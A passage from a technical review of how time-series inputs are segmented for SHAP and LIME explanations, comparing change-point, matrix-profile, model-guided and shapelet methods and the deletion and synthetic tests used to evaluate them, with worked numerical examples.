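where t is the last change point before s. The algorithm works through the series from left to right and drops any t that can no longer win. By day 5, for example, a single segment from day 1 costs 68.8, while a cut after day 4 brings the total to 6.5. No later solution will do better by running one segment from day 1, so the algorithm drops that option. Under mild conditions, this pruning makes the running time proportional to the length of the series.

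Other change-point methods take the number of change points as an input. Papadeas and colleagues tested several of them on classifiers, including binary segmentation, which makes the best single cut and then repeats the search in each part, and bottom-up segmentation, which starts from many short pieces and merges them. They also tried ClaSP, which scores a cut by how well a classifier can distinguish the stretches on either side. ClaSP found only one segment with its default period length, so they set that length by hand.

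Skandali prefers PELT because the user need not specify the number of change points, but the user must still choose the cost function and the penalty, which determine that number. The thesis also sets a length threshold as a share of the series. If a segment exceeds it, PELT runs again inside that segment with a smaller penalty, for up to three rounds in the main experiments. These extra cuts still depend only on the series.

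### Repeated patterns and symbols

Some series change in shape rather than level. For forecasting models, Schlegel and colleagues offer rules in TS-MULE based on the *matrix profile*. This profile records the distance from each stretch of m consecutive values to the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. A low value means the pattern recurs, and a high value means it is unusual.

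With m = 3, days 1 to 3 of the shop series (10, 12, 10) have the same shape as days 5 to 7 (20, 22, 20), so their distance is 0. Only the stretches that start on days 3 and 4 contain the jump, and their distance to the nearest match is about 2. The profile for the ten possible starting days is therefore

0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The slope rule places boundaries where the profile changes most steeply. With two boundaries, it cuts before day 3 and before day 5. The cut before day 5 marks the jump, but the cut before day 3 marks only the first stretch long enough to reach the jump. A variant sorts the profile first and looks for large gaps between the sorted values.

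The bin rules divide the range of the profile into k bins and group neighbouring points that fall into the same bin. Most points belong to several overlapping stretches, so the *bins-min* rule takes the lowest bin among them and *bins-max* takes the highest. With two bins, bins-max splits the twelve days into three segments, one of which is days 3 to 6. Bins-min puts all twelve days into a single segment, because every day belongs to at least one stretch that recurs.

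TS-MULE's SAX rule divides the range of the series' values into three bins, gives each bin a letter, and makes each run of the same letter a segment. A series labeled a, a, a, b, b, a, c, c, c has four segments. If there are fewer segments than the user requested, the rule adds one bin at a time until the number of segments is within ten percent of the target.

With three bins of equal width, the shop's series becomes four a's followed by eight c's, with one boundary, at the jump. With seven bins, 10 and 12 get different letters, as do 20 and 22, so each day becomes its own segment. In real data, small fluctuations around the edge of a bin have the same effect. Schlegel and colleagues observe that some of their rules produce very short segments, and suggest a minimum length.

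*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) also compares stretches of a series with their nearest neighbours, but it explains classifiers. It aims to represent a time series in a way that people find meaningful. Its segmentation rule, NNSegment, assumes that every value belongs either to a recurring pattern or to an anomaly. NNSegment slides a short window along the series, finds the most similar window for each position, and marks a possible change point where two adjacent windows have different nearest neighbours.

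LIMESegment then follows LIME's usual steps with two changes. It replaces masked segments with a background built from the frequencies that persist through the series, and it weights each altered series by its distance from the original under dynamic time warping, which tolerates small shifts in timing.

The user has to choose the number of change points, and the usual choice is two. Tran, Zhang and colleagues point out in *InteDisUX* that two change points give three segments, which have only eight on/off patterns. Because the background for a given series never varies, a hundred samples contain at most eight different inputs, and the duplicates give the linear model no new information.

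### Grouping variables and then cutting time

In a series with several variables, a change may affect only some of them. *GroupSegment-SHAP* therefore groups the variables and then divides each group into segments separately.

1. Measure the dependence between every pair of variables in the training data with HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion), which also detects nonlinear relationships.
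2. Cluster the variables so that strongly dependent ones share a group. The algorithm chooses the number of groups from a gap in the eigenvalues of the dependence matrix.
3. For each group, try every permitted cut in the input window and measure how much the values on the two sides differ.
4. Keep the best cut if the difference passes a threshold, then repeat the search on each side.
5. Treat each group over each of its segments as a player and estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders.

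The difference in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the left side, plus that within the right side, minus twice the average similarity between the sides. For the shop series, with a kernel width of 2, the squared MMD is 1.51 for a cut after day 4 and 0.25 for a cut after day 8. Unlike a comparison of means, MMD also responds to changes in the spread of the values or in the relationships between variables.

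The algorithm sets the threshold with a permutation test. It shuffles the time points 50 times, computes the MMD each time, and accepts a cut only if the MMD for the original order is larger than about 95% of the shuffled values. The test assumes that the order of the points would not matter if nothing had changed. But order always matters in a load series, because each hour resembles the one before. A slow daily rise can therefore pass as a change in distribution, and the limits on segment length and number may influence the segments more than the test does. The paper's averages are consistent with this, since the method produced about seven segments per group on smartphone motion data, where the minimum length allowed at most nine.

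The variable groups are also worth checking. For the S&P 500 stock index, the method put the opening, low and closing prices in one group and the daily high in a group by itself, although the four prices move together. The method reuses the groups it computed from the training data for all explanations, but it sets new time boundaries for each input.

### Splitting where the attribution is large

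Nayebi and colleagues built Dynamic WindowSHAP for classifiers, and it needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It starts with the whole input as one window and computes that window's Shapley value. It then halves every window whose value exceeds a threshold δ and recomputes all the values, repeating until no value exceeds δ or another round would create more than a set maximum number of windows. This is meant to keep windows long where little happens and make them short where the model is most responsive.

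Suppose a forecaster predicts day 13 of the shop's sales as

0.5 · day 12 + 0.25 · day 11 + 0.25 · day 10 = 21.5,

and any masked day takes a long-run average of 16. With δ = 2 and at most three windows, the procedure runs as follows.

| Round | Windows and their attributions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Days 1–12: 5.5 |
| 2 | Days 1–6: 0; days 7–12: 5.5 |
| 3 | Days 1–6: 0; days 7–9: 0; days 10–12: 5.5 |

PELT produced two segments, days 1–4 and days 5–12, with attributions of 0 and 5.5. Both explanations are correct, but the change-point segments attribute the 5.5 to all eight days since the jump, including five that the forecaster does not use. Dynamic WindowSHAP separates out the three days that the forecaster uses, even though sales stay level after the jump. Its boundaries do not mark the jump, which falls inside its segment for days 1–6.

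Change-point segments can also be more informative than those of Dynamic WindowSHAP. For a forecaster that returns the average of all twelve days, 17.7, the change-point segments have attributions of −1.7 and 3.3, which shows that the early days lower the forecast and the later ones raise it. Dynamic WindowSHAP gives the whole window an attribution of only 1.7, because the negative and positive contributions partly cancel. This is below the threshold, so the method stops with a single segment and doesn't separate them.

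The published algorithm also compares the signed attribution with δ, so it never splits a window whose attribution is large and negative. For forecasts, it should use the absolute value, because a window that lowers the forecast by 50 units matters as much as one that raises it by 50.

Halving restricts where the boundaries can fall. In the example, the three days the forecaster used happened to fill the last quarter of the window. If the forecaster had used days 6 and 7 instead, the first cut would have separated them.

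Model-guided boundaries also depend on the background. If masked days took the value 21 instead of 16, the original forecaster's attribution for the whole window would be 0.5, and Dynamic WindowSHAP would not split the window, even though the forecaster would still depend entirely on the last three days. Changing the background does not move PELT's boundaries, but it does change the segments' attributions.

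### Merging small segments and refining large ones

InteDisUX, the method of Tran and colleagues, starts with many small equal segments and merges neighbouring ones, the reverse of Dynamic WindowSHAP's approach.

It scores the segments with *integrated gradients*, which moves from a baseline input to the real one in small steps and records how sensitive the output is to each value along the way. A value's score is its average sensitivity times its difference from the baseline. A segment's score is the sum of the scores of its values, so merging two segments only requires adding their scores. The method requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network. It doesn't suit a boosted-tree forecaster, whose output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps.

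At each step, InteDisUX computes two quantities for every possible merge of two neighbouring segments. The *discrimination gain* is the increase in the average distance between the values of consecutive segments. The *faithfulness gain* is the increase in how far the probability of the true class falls when the method reverses the order of values in the top-scoring segment. Among the merges where neither gain is negative, InteDisUX chooses the one with the largest discrimination gain. It stops when no merge qualifies.

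Tran and colleagues describe InteDisUX as the first method to use information from the model to improve the segments in a time-series explanation, but Dynamic WindowSHAP did so earlier. InteDisUX also relies on the model less than its description suggests, because it ranks candidate merges by the distance between values and uses the model to decide whether to reject a merge.

The shop example shows how this can go wrong for a forecaster. Suppose there are four segments of three days and the forecaster uses only days 10–12. Days 7–9 and days 10–12 both contain only 20s and 22s, so the distance between them is zero, and no other merge has a larger discrimination gain. The faithfulness condition does not prevent this merge. Days 10–12 are 22, 20, 22, so reversing them leaves the forecast unchanged. Reversing the merged days 7–12 lowers the forecast by 1, which counts as an improvement. InteDisUX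 may therefore join three days that the forecaster ignores to the three that it uses. Reversal tests whether the order within a segment matters, but a forecaster can depend heavily on a segment's level without depending on its order.

Using the true class is also difficult in live forecasting, because the outcome is not yet known. An adaptation would have to measure how much the forecast itself changes.

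Skandali's hierarchical splitting combines the two families more openly.

1. Cut the series with PELT and compute an attribution for each segment against the rest of the series.
2. Select the segments with the largest absolute attributions.
3. Run PELT inside each of these with a lower penalty, and keep the cuts if it finds any.
4. Compute Shapley values for the new pieces, with everything outside the parent segment left at its real values.
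5. Multiply the pieces' values by one factor so that they add up to the parent's attribution.

The method uses the model's response to choose which segments to refine and the series values to choose where to cut them. In the shop example, it would choose to refine days 5–12, but the series level is constant there. A penalty above 1.14 leaves the segment whole and a lower one breaks it into eight single days, so no penalty isolates days 10–12 as one segment.

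The rescaling in step 5 can also reverse the signs of the pieces' scores. A parent's attribution averages its effect with the rest of the series present and its effect with the rest masked, while the pieces are scored only with the rest present. Suppose a parent adds −2 to the output when the rest is present and 10 when it is masked. The parent's attribution is 4, but its pieces' scores sum to −2, so rescaling multiplies each score by −2 and reverses its sign. Reporting the scores without rescaling, and stating that they were computed with the rest of the series present, would avoid this.

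### Segments from learned shapes

Some recent methods for classifiers learn typical patterns, called *shapelets*, from a labelled training set. ShapeX (Huang, Jin and colleagues, *SHAPEX*, 2025) slides each shapelet along the input and makes a segment wherever the match is strong enough. It then computes Shapley values for these segments, filling masked stretches with a straight line between their edges. In a heartbeat signal, a segment might cover the spike that a cardiologist would examine.

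The same pattern can mean different things in different contexts, as a fast heartbeat does during exercise and at rest. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength of each match using a summary of the whole series, so a pattern can form a segment in one input and not in another. CoLaX never changes the values outside its candidate segments, so its attributions do not cover any information the model uses from those values.

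Both methods train their own network but don't need the gradients of the model they explain. This training depends on class labels, so a forecasting version would need another way to learn which shapes matter.

| Method | What places the boundaries | Main settings | Model gradients | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-MULE | Series | Number of segments, pattern length | No | Forecasters |
| LIMESegment | Series | Number of change points | No | Classifiers |
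| PELT segments | Series | Cost, penalty, longest segment | No | Classifiers, in Skandali's thesis |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Series | Test level, shortest segment, cap | No | Both |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | Model | Threshold, cap | No | Classifiers |
| InteDisUX | Series and model | Number of initial segments | Yes | Classifiers |
| Hierarchical splitting | Model selects, series cuts | Number of segments to refine, penalties | No | Classifiers |
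| ShapeX and CoLaX | Learned shapes | Number of shapes, match threshold | No | Classifiers |

### Explanations that are harder to compare

Adaptive boundaries can follow a real event closely, but two forecasts may then have different segments, which makes their attributions hard to compare. In the stock-market example in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, the model predicts the next day's return from 20 trading days. Before a sharp fall in April 2022, the most important input was a pair of moving averages in the segment covering the last seven days, with an attribution of −0.009. In a calm period, it was the same pair in a segment covering the last ten days, with −0.008. An analyst cannot tell from these figures whether the model relied more on the recent averages before the fall, because the two attributions cover different stretches of time.

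At least one detail in that comparison must also be wrong. The ten-day segment is listed as the fourth in its group, which leaves ten days for the three earlier segments, but at the stated minimum of four days each, they would need at least twelve.

The number of segments varies too. Tran and colleagues found that InteDisUX produced different numbers of segments for daily pedestrian counts, which depend on local events, but nearly always the same number for outlines of hands. A planner comparing this Monday's forecast with last Monday's may therefore see three segments one week and six the next. With SHAP, the change in the number of segments can by itself change some of the attributions.

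Small changes in the settings can greatly change the explanation. When Skandali varied the number of change points in LIMESegment, the top-ranked segments for each of two example series did not overlap. A user who saw only one of these explanations would not know that another reasonable setting highlights a different part of the series.

Boundaries chosen from the model's response can also follow noise, because methods that sample coalitions estimate each attribution with some error. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of 1 and a segment is split when the estimate exceeds 2. A window that has no effect on the forecast will pass this threshold in about 2.3% of cases. Among twenty such windows with independent errors, at least one will pass in 37% of cases, and its boundaries will suggest detail where there is none. Choosing the boundaries with one set of random samples and computing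 the reported attributions with another keeps the error that caused the split out of the reported values, but the unnecessary boundaries remain.

Tran and colleagues report that as the number of initial segments grows, InteDisUX usually becomes less stable when noise is added to the input, although its faithfulness score improves. The improvement is less informative than the decline in stability because the method uses the faithfulness score to choose merges.

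### Minimum lengths, caps and shared segments

A minimum segment length stops an algorithm from making a single point its own segment. GroupSegment-SHAP sets this minimum to about a tenth of the input window, but to 4 days out of 20 for the stock data. On data from an electricity transformer, where the model predicts a number, raising the minimum from 4 to 16 steps changed the method's deletion-based faithfulness score by less than 10%. The explanations themselves may still have changed, because different segments can reach similar scores.

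The minimum can also prevent PELT from placing a boundary where the data change. If the shop required segments of at least five days, PELT would place its boundary after day 5 and group the first high-sales day with the low-sales days. The problem is worst for new events. With a three-day minimum, a jump cannot have its own segment until three days after it begins, even though a short-term forecaster may respond to it immediately.

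A cap on the number of segments keeps the explanation readable and the computation manageable. In Dynamic WindowSHAP, a cap can also end the search before the algorithm has refined every important window. A report should therefore state whether the algorithm stopped because it found nothing more to split or because it reached the cap.

Neither limit makes the segments the same for every forecast. To do that, Skandali proposes two ways to compute one set of boundaries for a whole dataset. In the voting method, PELT cuts each series separately, and each change point counts as a vote for its position and, optionally, for nearby ones. Positions with enough votes become shared boundaries. The other method treats each series as one variable of a single large series, rescales each to the same mean and spread, and uses PELT to find one set of cuts for all of them.

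The result of voting depends on the tolerance for nearby positions. Suppose ten daily load curves show the evening rise at 17:00 in three cases, 18:00 in four and 19:00 in three, and a boundary needs six votes. Without tolerance, no hour qualifies. If each change point also votes for the hours on either side, 18:00 gets ten votes, and 17:00 and 19:00 get seven each. The published rule keeps all three, which creates two segments of one hour. Keeping only the position with the most votes in each cluster would leave one boundary at 18:00, matching the single evening rise in each curve.

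Both methods also assume that a position means the same thing in every series. This is reasonable for heartbeats or gestures that all start at the same point. A forecaster's input window moves, so shared boundaries suit only forecasts made at the same hour each day, unless the votes are counted by hour of the day instead of position in the window. Shared boundaries also lose some of the benefit of adaptive segments, because boundaries common to most days will rarely line up with an unusual event such as a strike.

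An analyst comparing only two forecasts can combine the boundaries from both and explain each forecast again with the combined set. In the stock example, cutting both windows seven and ten days before the end would give each a segment for the last seven days and another for the three days before that. The attributions would then cover the same stretches, but each explanation would have a few more players.

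## Testing which segmentation describes the model best

SHAP can compute correct values for each of the many reasonable ways to segment an input window, so correct values don't show which segmentation describes the model best. Researchers use two kinds of test for this. A deletion test masks the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how the forecast changes. A synthetic test uses artificial data with known drivers and checks whether the explanation identifies them.

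### How a deletion test works

1. Spread each segment's attribution over its time points, so that every method ranks the same points.
2. Mask the highest-ranked points, for example the top 10%.
3. Run the model and record how much its output or its error changes.
4. Mask the next batch of points, and repeat until the whole window is masked.

A good ranking produces large changes early, so the area under the curve of changes is large. An insertion test starts from a fully masked window and restores the highest-ranked points first.

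The linear shop forecaster predicted 111 for April, with attributions of 12 for March, 1 for February and −2 for January. Masking the months in that order moves the forecast to 99, 98 and 100, changes of 12, 13 and 11 from the original. The reverse order gives 113, 112 and 100, changes of 2, 1 and 11. The average change is 12 for the first order and 4.7 for its reverse, so the ranking that starts with March does better on this test.

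Many tests record the forecast's error instead of the forecast, which can hide a large change in the forecast. Suppose actual sales in April were 105, the original forecast was 111, and masking March lowers it to 99. The squared error is 36 both times, although the forecast fell by 12. Averaging over many forecasts reduces this problem, but a test of one forecast should measure the change in the forecast.

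The deletion test's result also depends on whether an explanation ranks segments by total contribution or by contribution per hour. Suppose a 20-hour segment contributes 10 units to a linear forecast and a 2-hour segment contributes 4, each spread evenly over its hours. If the test masks two hours, ranking by total means masking part of the long segment, which removes 1 unit, while ranking by contribution per hour means masking the short segment, which removes 4. The test therefore scores the second ranking higher, even if a planner cares more about the segment that contributes 10.

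### Tests that mask the way the explainer does

A deletion test needs replacement values, just as LIME and SHAP do. If the test and the explanation use the same ones, the explanation has an advantage. Suppose a model forecasts 0.6 · lag 1 + 0.2 · lag 12, lag 1 is 105, lag 12 is 130, and both have a mean of 100. If the replacement value is the mean, the attributions are 3 for lag 1 and 6 for lag 12. If it is zero, they are 63 and 26.

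| Background of the explanation | Top-ranked lag | Change if the test inserts the mean | Change if the test inserts zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Lag 12 | 6 | 26 |
| Zero | Lag 1 | 3 | 63 |

Each explanation wins the test that uses its own background. The reversal in GRAIL's results for classifiers, described earlier, follows the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this problem for forecasters. They ranked the values in the input windows of nine combinations of dataset and model, each trained three times, and masked them in steps of 10%. Their score is

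S = Σ 0.8^(j−1) · (U at step j−1 − U at step j),

where U is 1 for the model's accuracy on the full input and 0 for its accuracy on a fully masked one. Early losses count most. If U falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0 in three steps, S is 0.90. If it falls by 0.1 at each of ten steps, S is 0.45.

They first replaced the masked values with training means, as their own Shapley method does, and then repeated the test with values estimated from the remaining inputs. The rankings, windows and masking steps stayed the same. PAX-TS, the competing method in the table, scores each value by perturbing it locally.

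| Values inserted by the test | Median S, Shapley ranking | Median S, PAX-TS | Runs in which the Shapley ranking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training means | 0.931 | 0.902 | 24 of 27 |
| Conditional estimates | 0.097 | 0.212 | 3 of 27 |

On the ETTh1 dataset, the conditional estimates reconstructed the masked values worse than plain means did in 22 of 72 checks. But ETTh1 does not explain the reversal, because without it the Shapley ranking still beat a ranking based on removing one value at a time in only 5 of 18 runs.

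A replacement that suits short segments may not suit long ones, so giving two segmentations the same background doesn't solve the problem. A comparison is more convincing if its result holds for at least two kinds of replacement, including one that the explainer did not use.

### Tests on data with known drivers

In a synthetic test, the researcher decides which variables matter and when, generates data accordingly, trains a model and explains its forecasts. A common score for the explanation is the *intersection over union* (IoU). It is the number of points that the researcher made important and the explanation highlights, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. If the researcher makes 20 points important and the explanation highlights 20, of which 10 are correct, the IoU is 10/30 = 0.33.

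Even when we know what drives the data, the model may have learned to use a correlated substitute, in which case a faithful explanation will get a low score. The test also favours methods whose segments are similar in shape to the planted pattern.

Two studies of the same method show how much the results depend on the shape of the planted signal. *GroupSegment-SHAP* uses synthetic windows of 100 steps and 12 variables. Each planted signal covers a group of related variables over one of five segments. GroupSegment-SHAP had an average IoU of 0.403, compared with 0.324 for SequenceSHAP, which uses the same time segments for every variable, and only 0.085 for WindowSHAP and TSHAP. According to the paper, this design may favour its own method.

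Zhao and colleagues instead used a variant of their synthetic data described earlier, in which two variables each carried a signal, centred on positions 9 and 17 of a 24-step window. GroupSegment-SHAP did not rank these variables highest and placed the signals' centres at 13.0 and 11.5, while Shapley values for single points placed them at 9.4 and 16.4. The values in these data were independent from one step to the next, so there were no change points to find. GroupSegment-SHAP also grouped variables together, so it could not separate these two from the others.

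Each paper's method thus performed best on data with the structure it assumes. A practitioner will learn more from synthetic data containing events like those in the real series, such as a two-day cold spell in a load history.

### Early tests on forecasts and engine life

In 2021, Schlegel and colleagues compared segmentations for forecasting models. They used two Beijing air-quality datasets with 24-step windows and one road-traffic dataset with 72-step windows. For each of three neural networks, they replaced the highest-ranked points with zeros and measured the percentage change in squared error. They divided this change by the change from masking random positions, so a score above 1 means the explanation did better than chance.

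Uniform segments worked well on the 24-step windows. The slope rule, which cuts where the matrix profile changes most steeply, did better on the 72-step windows. This may mean that longer windows benefit from adaptive segments, but the 72-step data also covered a different subject. No segmentation seemed to work for one network on the traffic data, possibly because that network forecast much less accurately than the others.

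The score ignores whether masking raises or lowers the error, so masking that lowers the error by 20% scores 2 if random masking raises it by 10%. Masking a segment also hides a run of neighbouring points, whereas random positions are mostly scattered, so a score above 1 may partly reflect the effect of a long gap.

*On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) uses LIME and SHAP to explain a neural network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will keep working. The network outputs a number, but not a future value of the input series. Each input has 20 variables over 160 time steps. The paper combines five replacements with two segmentations, one uniform and one that minimises the squared distance between the values and their segment's mean. It scores the explanations of 256 inputs on eight measures.

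The published results are broken down by replacement but not by segmentation, so we can't tell from them which segmentation was better. Scores differ greatly on *selectivity*, the study's deletion test, where higher is better.

| Replacement used by the explainer | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.835 | 0.800 |
| One | 0.728 | 0.692 |
| Normal noise | 0.582 | 0.581 |
| Segment's own mean | 0.573 | 0.582 |
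| Uniform noise | 0.560 | 0.581 |

Solís-Martín and colleagues describe the test as removing a feature "by setting it to zero for example". If they used zeros throughout, explanations that also used zeros had an advantage in the test.

The result for segment means may also be unreliable. The researchers also checked whether identical inputs got matching explanations. They always did when segments were replaced with zeros, but with segment means, LIME's explanations matched only 0.4% of the time, about as rarely as with random noise. Calculating a mean isn't random, so something else in the procedure must have varied.

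### Eight segmentations for classifiers

Papadeas and colleagues made a much broader comparison, but only for classifiers. They tested equal segments and seven adaptive methods on five datasets, with series ranging from 150 points (gesture recordings) to 4,767 (star brightness). The four models were a convolutional network (ResNet), a random forest, and two classifiers that compute simple features from the series (MiniRocket and QUANT).

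The choice of segmentation made little difference for most combinations of dataset and model. Equal segments were usually as good as the alternatives or better, and they took no computation to find. One reason is that the other methods often produced similar segments.

The study used two deletion tests, InterpretTime and AUC Difference. InterpretTime masks only points with positive attributions, and the researchers ran it with four kinds of replacement based on noise or means. AUC Difference ranks points by the absolute value of their attributions and replaces them with values from the average series of another class. Its score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so the best possible score is close to 1.

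The segmentation mattered more for ResNet on the star data, but the best choice depended on the test. Three methods, including binary segmentation, did worse than the others when the explanation used a zero background and the test inserted Gaussian noise. They did better when the test inserted the overall mean, especially if the explanation used an average background. These three methods cut the star data into very uneven segments. Papadeas and colleagues point out that the mean of a short segment can be far from the overall mean, which affects how much the segment changes when the overall mean replaces it.

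The tests also gave conflicting results about the background. For MiniRocket on the gesture data, AUC Difference favoured the average background and InterpretTime favoured zeros. When the explanations used the average background, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then recovered as InterpretTime masked more points. InterpretTime's score is hard to interpret here because it is based on the assumption that accuracy keeps falling.

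Dividing each segment's value by its length improved the scores in most cases. The gains were largest for methods with uneven segments and almost zero for methods with equal segments, because dividing every value by the same length leaves the ranking unchanged. Some of this gain comes from the test itself, which masks a fixed number of points and therefore favors a ranking by value per point, as in the example of the 20-hour and 2-hour segments.

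Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method that places them. However, they report no experiment that varies the number while keeping the method fixed, so their results do not establish this.

### Varying the number and width of segments

Skandali's thesis did include such experiments, also on classifiers. For LIMESegment, Skandali varied the number of change points, reversed the order of the values in the top-ranked segment, and measured the average change in the probability of the predicted class. The columns show the number of change points.

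| Dataset | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | – | 0.204 | 0.072 | 0.040 | – | 0.001 |
| Chinatown | 0.258 | – | 0.305 | 0.371 | – | 0.004 |
| Strawberry | – | – | 0.151 | 0.251 | 0.295 | 0.233 |

On Coffee, the score falls almost to zero as the number of change points rises from 3 to 15. But the test reverses only one segment, and that segment tends to be shorter when there are more change points. A Coffee series has 286 points, so the average segment has about 72 points with 3 change points and 18 with 15. Chinatown series have only 24 points, so with 15 change points their segments average 1.5 points, and reversing a one-point segment changes nothing. The low scores therefore do not show that explanations with many segments are less faithful.

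The increases on Chinatown and Strawberry are more informative, because the scores rose while the average segment became shorter.

Skandali's experiment with TSHAP is fairer because the test masks 10% of the time points whatever the width of the sliding window. It sets the points with the highest positive attributions to zero, does the same separately for the negative ones, and compares the two predictions. A higher score means the signs and ranking of the attributions match the model's response better.

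| Dataset | Window of 1% of the series | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.024 | 0.269 | 0.339 | 0.225 |
| ECG200 | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | 0.277 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.026 |
| Strawberry | 0.046 | 0.298 | 0.345 | 0.423 |

Each of these four datasets has a different best width. On Coffee, the narrowest window scores below zero, so masking the supposedly positive points lowered the prediction less than masking the negative ones. This is good evidence that width can matter a great deal for classifiers and that no single percentage suits every series. The experiment did not vary boundary placement, so it cannot show whether width matters more than placement. Coffee and Strawberry also contain food spectra rather than measurements over time, so they are a poor guide to load or sales data.

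### Change-based and equal segments in a load forecaster

*GroupSegment-SHAP* compares equal-length segments with the same number of change-based segments on a forecasting task. The ETTm1 dataset contains seven variables recorded from an electricity transformer every 15 minutes. The model, an LSTM that reads the window in both directions, predicts the load one hour ahead. The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked values with each variable's mean and measures how much the error increases.

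| Variables | Change-based segments | Equal segments | Average number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| In groups | 25.86 | 23.25 | 23.84 |
| Separate | 18.15 | 20.79 | 41.41 |

The paper concludes that change-based segments are more faithful than fixed ones. The first row supports this, but equal segments were more faithful by about the same margin when each variable was kept separate. The advantage of change-based segments therefore seems to depend on grouping the variables first.

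Other results in the paper suggest that even this conclusion is uncertain. In a separate experiment meant to change only the grouping, change-based segments scored 28.34 with grouped variables and 22.11 with separate ones. These scores are 2.5 and 4.0 higher than the table's scores for what appear to be the same two configurations, while change-based and equal segments differ by only about 2.6. The two experiments may have used different test windows, but the comparison of segments has no error ranges to show whether a difference of 2.6 is meaningful. Changing only the minimum segment length moved the score by up to 2.4.

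Another useful control would keep the lengths of the change-based segments but shuffle their order. If the shuffled segments scored just as well, the benefit would come from having segments of different lengths, not from placing boundaries where the data change.

GroupSegment-SHAP had a better deletion score than the other published methods on all four of the paper's datasets, two with numerical outputs and two with classes. On ETTm1 it scored 26.5, compared with 24.4 for TSHAP and 17.3 for WindowSHAP. Its lead over TSHAP was 4% with a Transformer and 10% with Mamba, another neural network for sequences. These comparisons change the variable groups and the time segments together, so they don't isolate the effect of the segments. Every method was also limited to the same number of model runs, which puts methods with many players at a disadvantage. KernelSHAP had 672 players, one for each input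 value, while GroupSegment-SHAP had about 24.

GroupSegment-SHAP also fills masked values with variable means when it computes attributions, so the main deletion test masks values the same way as the method. Using zeros instead lowered its score on ETTm1 by 4.0%, and using noise lowered it by 4.8%. The paper reports these checks only for GroupSegment-SHAP, so they do not show whether it would still beat the other methods with zeros or noise.

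In the background test mentioned earlier, WindowSHAP and TSHAP were also fairly stable, while KernelSHAP's attributions changed most. But GroupSegment-SHAP uses only the mean of each variable in the background set, which contains up to 3,000 training samples. The standard error of a mean of 3,000 independent values is less than 2% of their standard deviation, so with sets of that size, the ten replacements would have been almost identical. Comparing a winter background with a summer one would be a harder test of stability.

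### Daily segments and masking inside the network

Hertel and colleagues tested daily segments on synthetic load data for which they could calculate a correct explanation. They generated two-week series with daily and weekly patterns, a small effect of the month, random holidays, a variable that scales the load, and two variables of pure noise. The models used the first week to forecast the second. To find the correct attributions, they applied SHAP to the process that generated the data and drew 1,000 replacements for absent inputs, consistent with the remaining inputs.

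They expressed each input's importance as a percentage of the total and measured the average error in percentage points. They also trained the models five times on real load and electricity price data to see how much the importances varied between training runs.

| Method | Units for past load | Importance error, synthetic data | Standard deviation across runs, load | Standard deviation across runs, prices |
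|---|---|---|---|---|
| PermutationSHAP | Single hours | 7.98 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| WindowSHAP | Days | 5.41 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| SHAPformer | Days | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.82 |

PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP explain the same standard Transformer, so comparing them is the fairest way to judge the effect of grouping. WindowSHAP, which used daily segments and one player per outside variable, had an error about a third lower. However, the two methods also choose replacement values differently. This version of WindowSHAP copies whole days from the training data and shifts the calendar consistently, while PermutationSHAP can put Friday noon directly after Monday midnight. WindowSHAP also gave some importance to the noise variables, which PermutationSHAP correctly ignored. Hertel and colleagues did not try other segment lengths, so we cannot conclude from their results that a day is the best choice.

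SHAPformer both forecasts and explains its forecasts. It is a Transformer, which combines information from different time steps using attention weights that add up to 1. To mask a day, SHAPformer sets the weights of its hours to zero and redistributes the full weight among the remaining hours. If seven days had equal weights of 1/7, masking three would leave the other four with 1/4 each. The training procedure masks each day and each outside variable half the time, so the network learns to forecast from incomplete inputs. The value of a coalition is therefore a forecast that the network has learned to make, rather than its output on invented data.

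This made the typical error in forecasts of real load about 1% higher than the standard Transformer's, at 265.9 megawatts instead of 263.1. SHAPformer was more accurate than the Transformer on electricity prices. Training it took about 13 times as long on the load data and twice as long on the prices.

SHAPformer's much lower importance error does not show that it explains an existing forecaster better, because the other two methods explain a different model, which was not trained on incomplete inputs. The correct attributions also describe the process that generated the data, and a model can forecast well without following that process. On the real load data, the two models were about equally accurate, but SHAPformer's most important input was past load, while the standard Transformer's explanations emphasised the hour and the day of the week. Hertel and colleagues consider both reasonable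 ways to forecast load.

SHAPformer's importances also varied more between training runs than those of the other SHAP methods, and two to four times as much as WindowSHAP's. This variation comes from the models as well as the explanations. A team that retrains SHAPformer every month can expect an input's share of the importance to move by one or two percentage points even if the market hasn't changed.

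### The case for scoring single values

Segments reduce computation, but scoring single values can also be fast with TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues. In their synthetic comparison, TempShap took 0.5 seconds to score every value in all the test windows, each with 24 steps and 8 variables. GroupSegment-SHAP took 64.2 seconds despite having far fewer players, mostly because it had to compute the groups and boundaries.

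TempShap saves model runs by using every random order both forwards and backwards. Each value in a pair comes last in one of the two directions, so averaging the directions gives each value exactly half of the pair's joint effect, as the Shapley formula requires. If the game has only single-point and pairwise effects, as the squared error of a linear forecaster does, one order and its reverse are enough for exact results.

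Other forecasters need more orders, but pairing each order with its reverse can still help. For an LSTM on weather data, the relative error of the attributions was 0.22 with one such pair, compared with 0.60 for two independent orders. For a Transformer on exchange rates, one pair did not help (1.75 compared with 1.64), and the error was still 0.36 after 32 pairs. Estimates of single values within a practical compute budget are therefore not always accurate.

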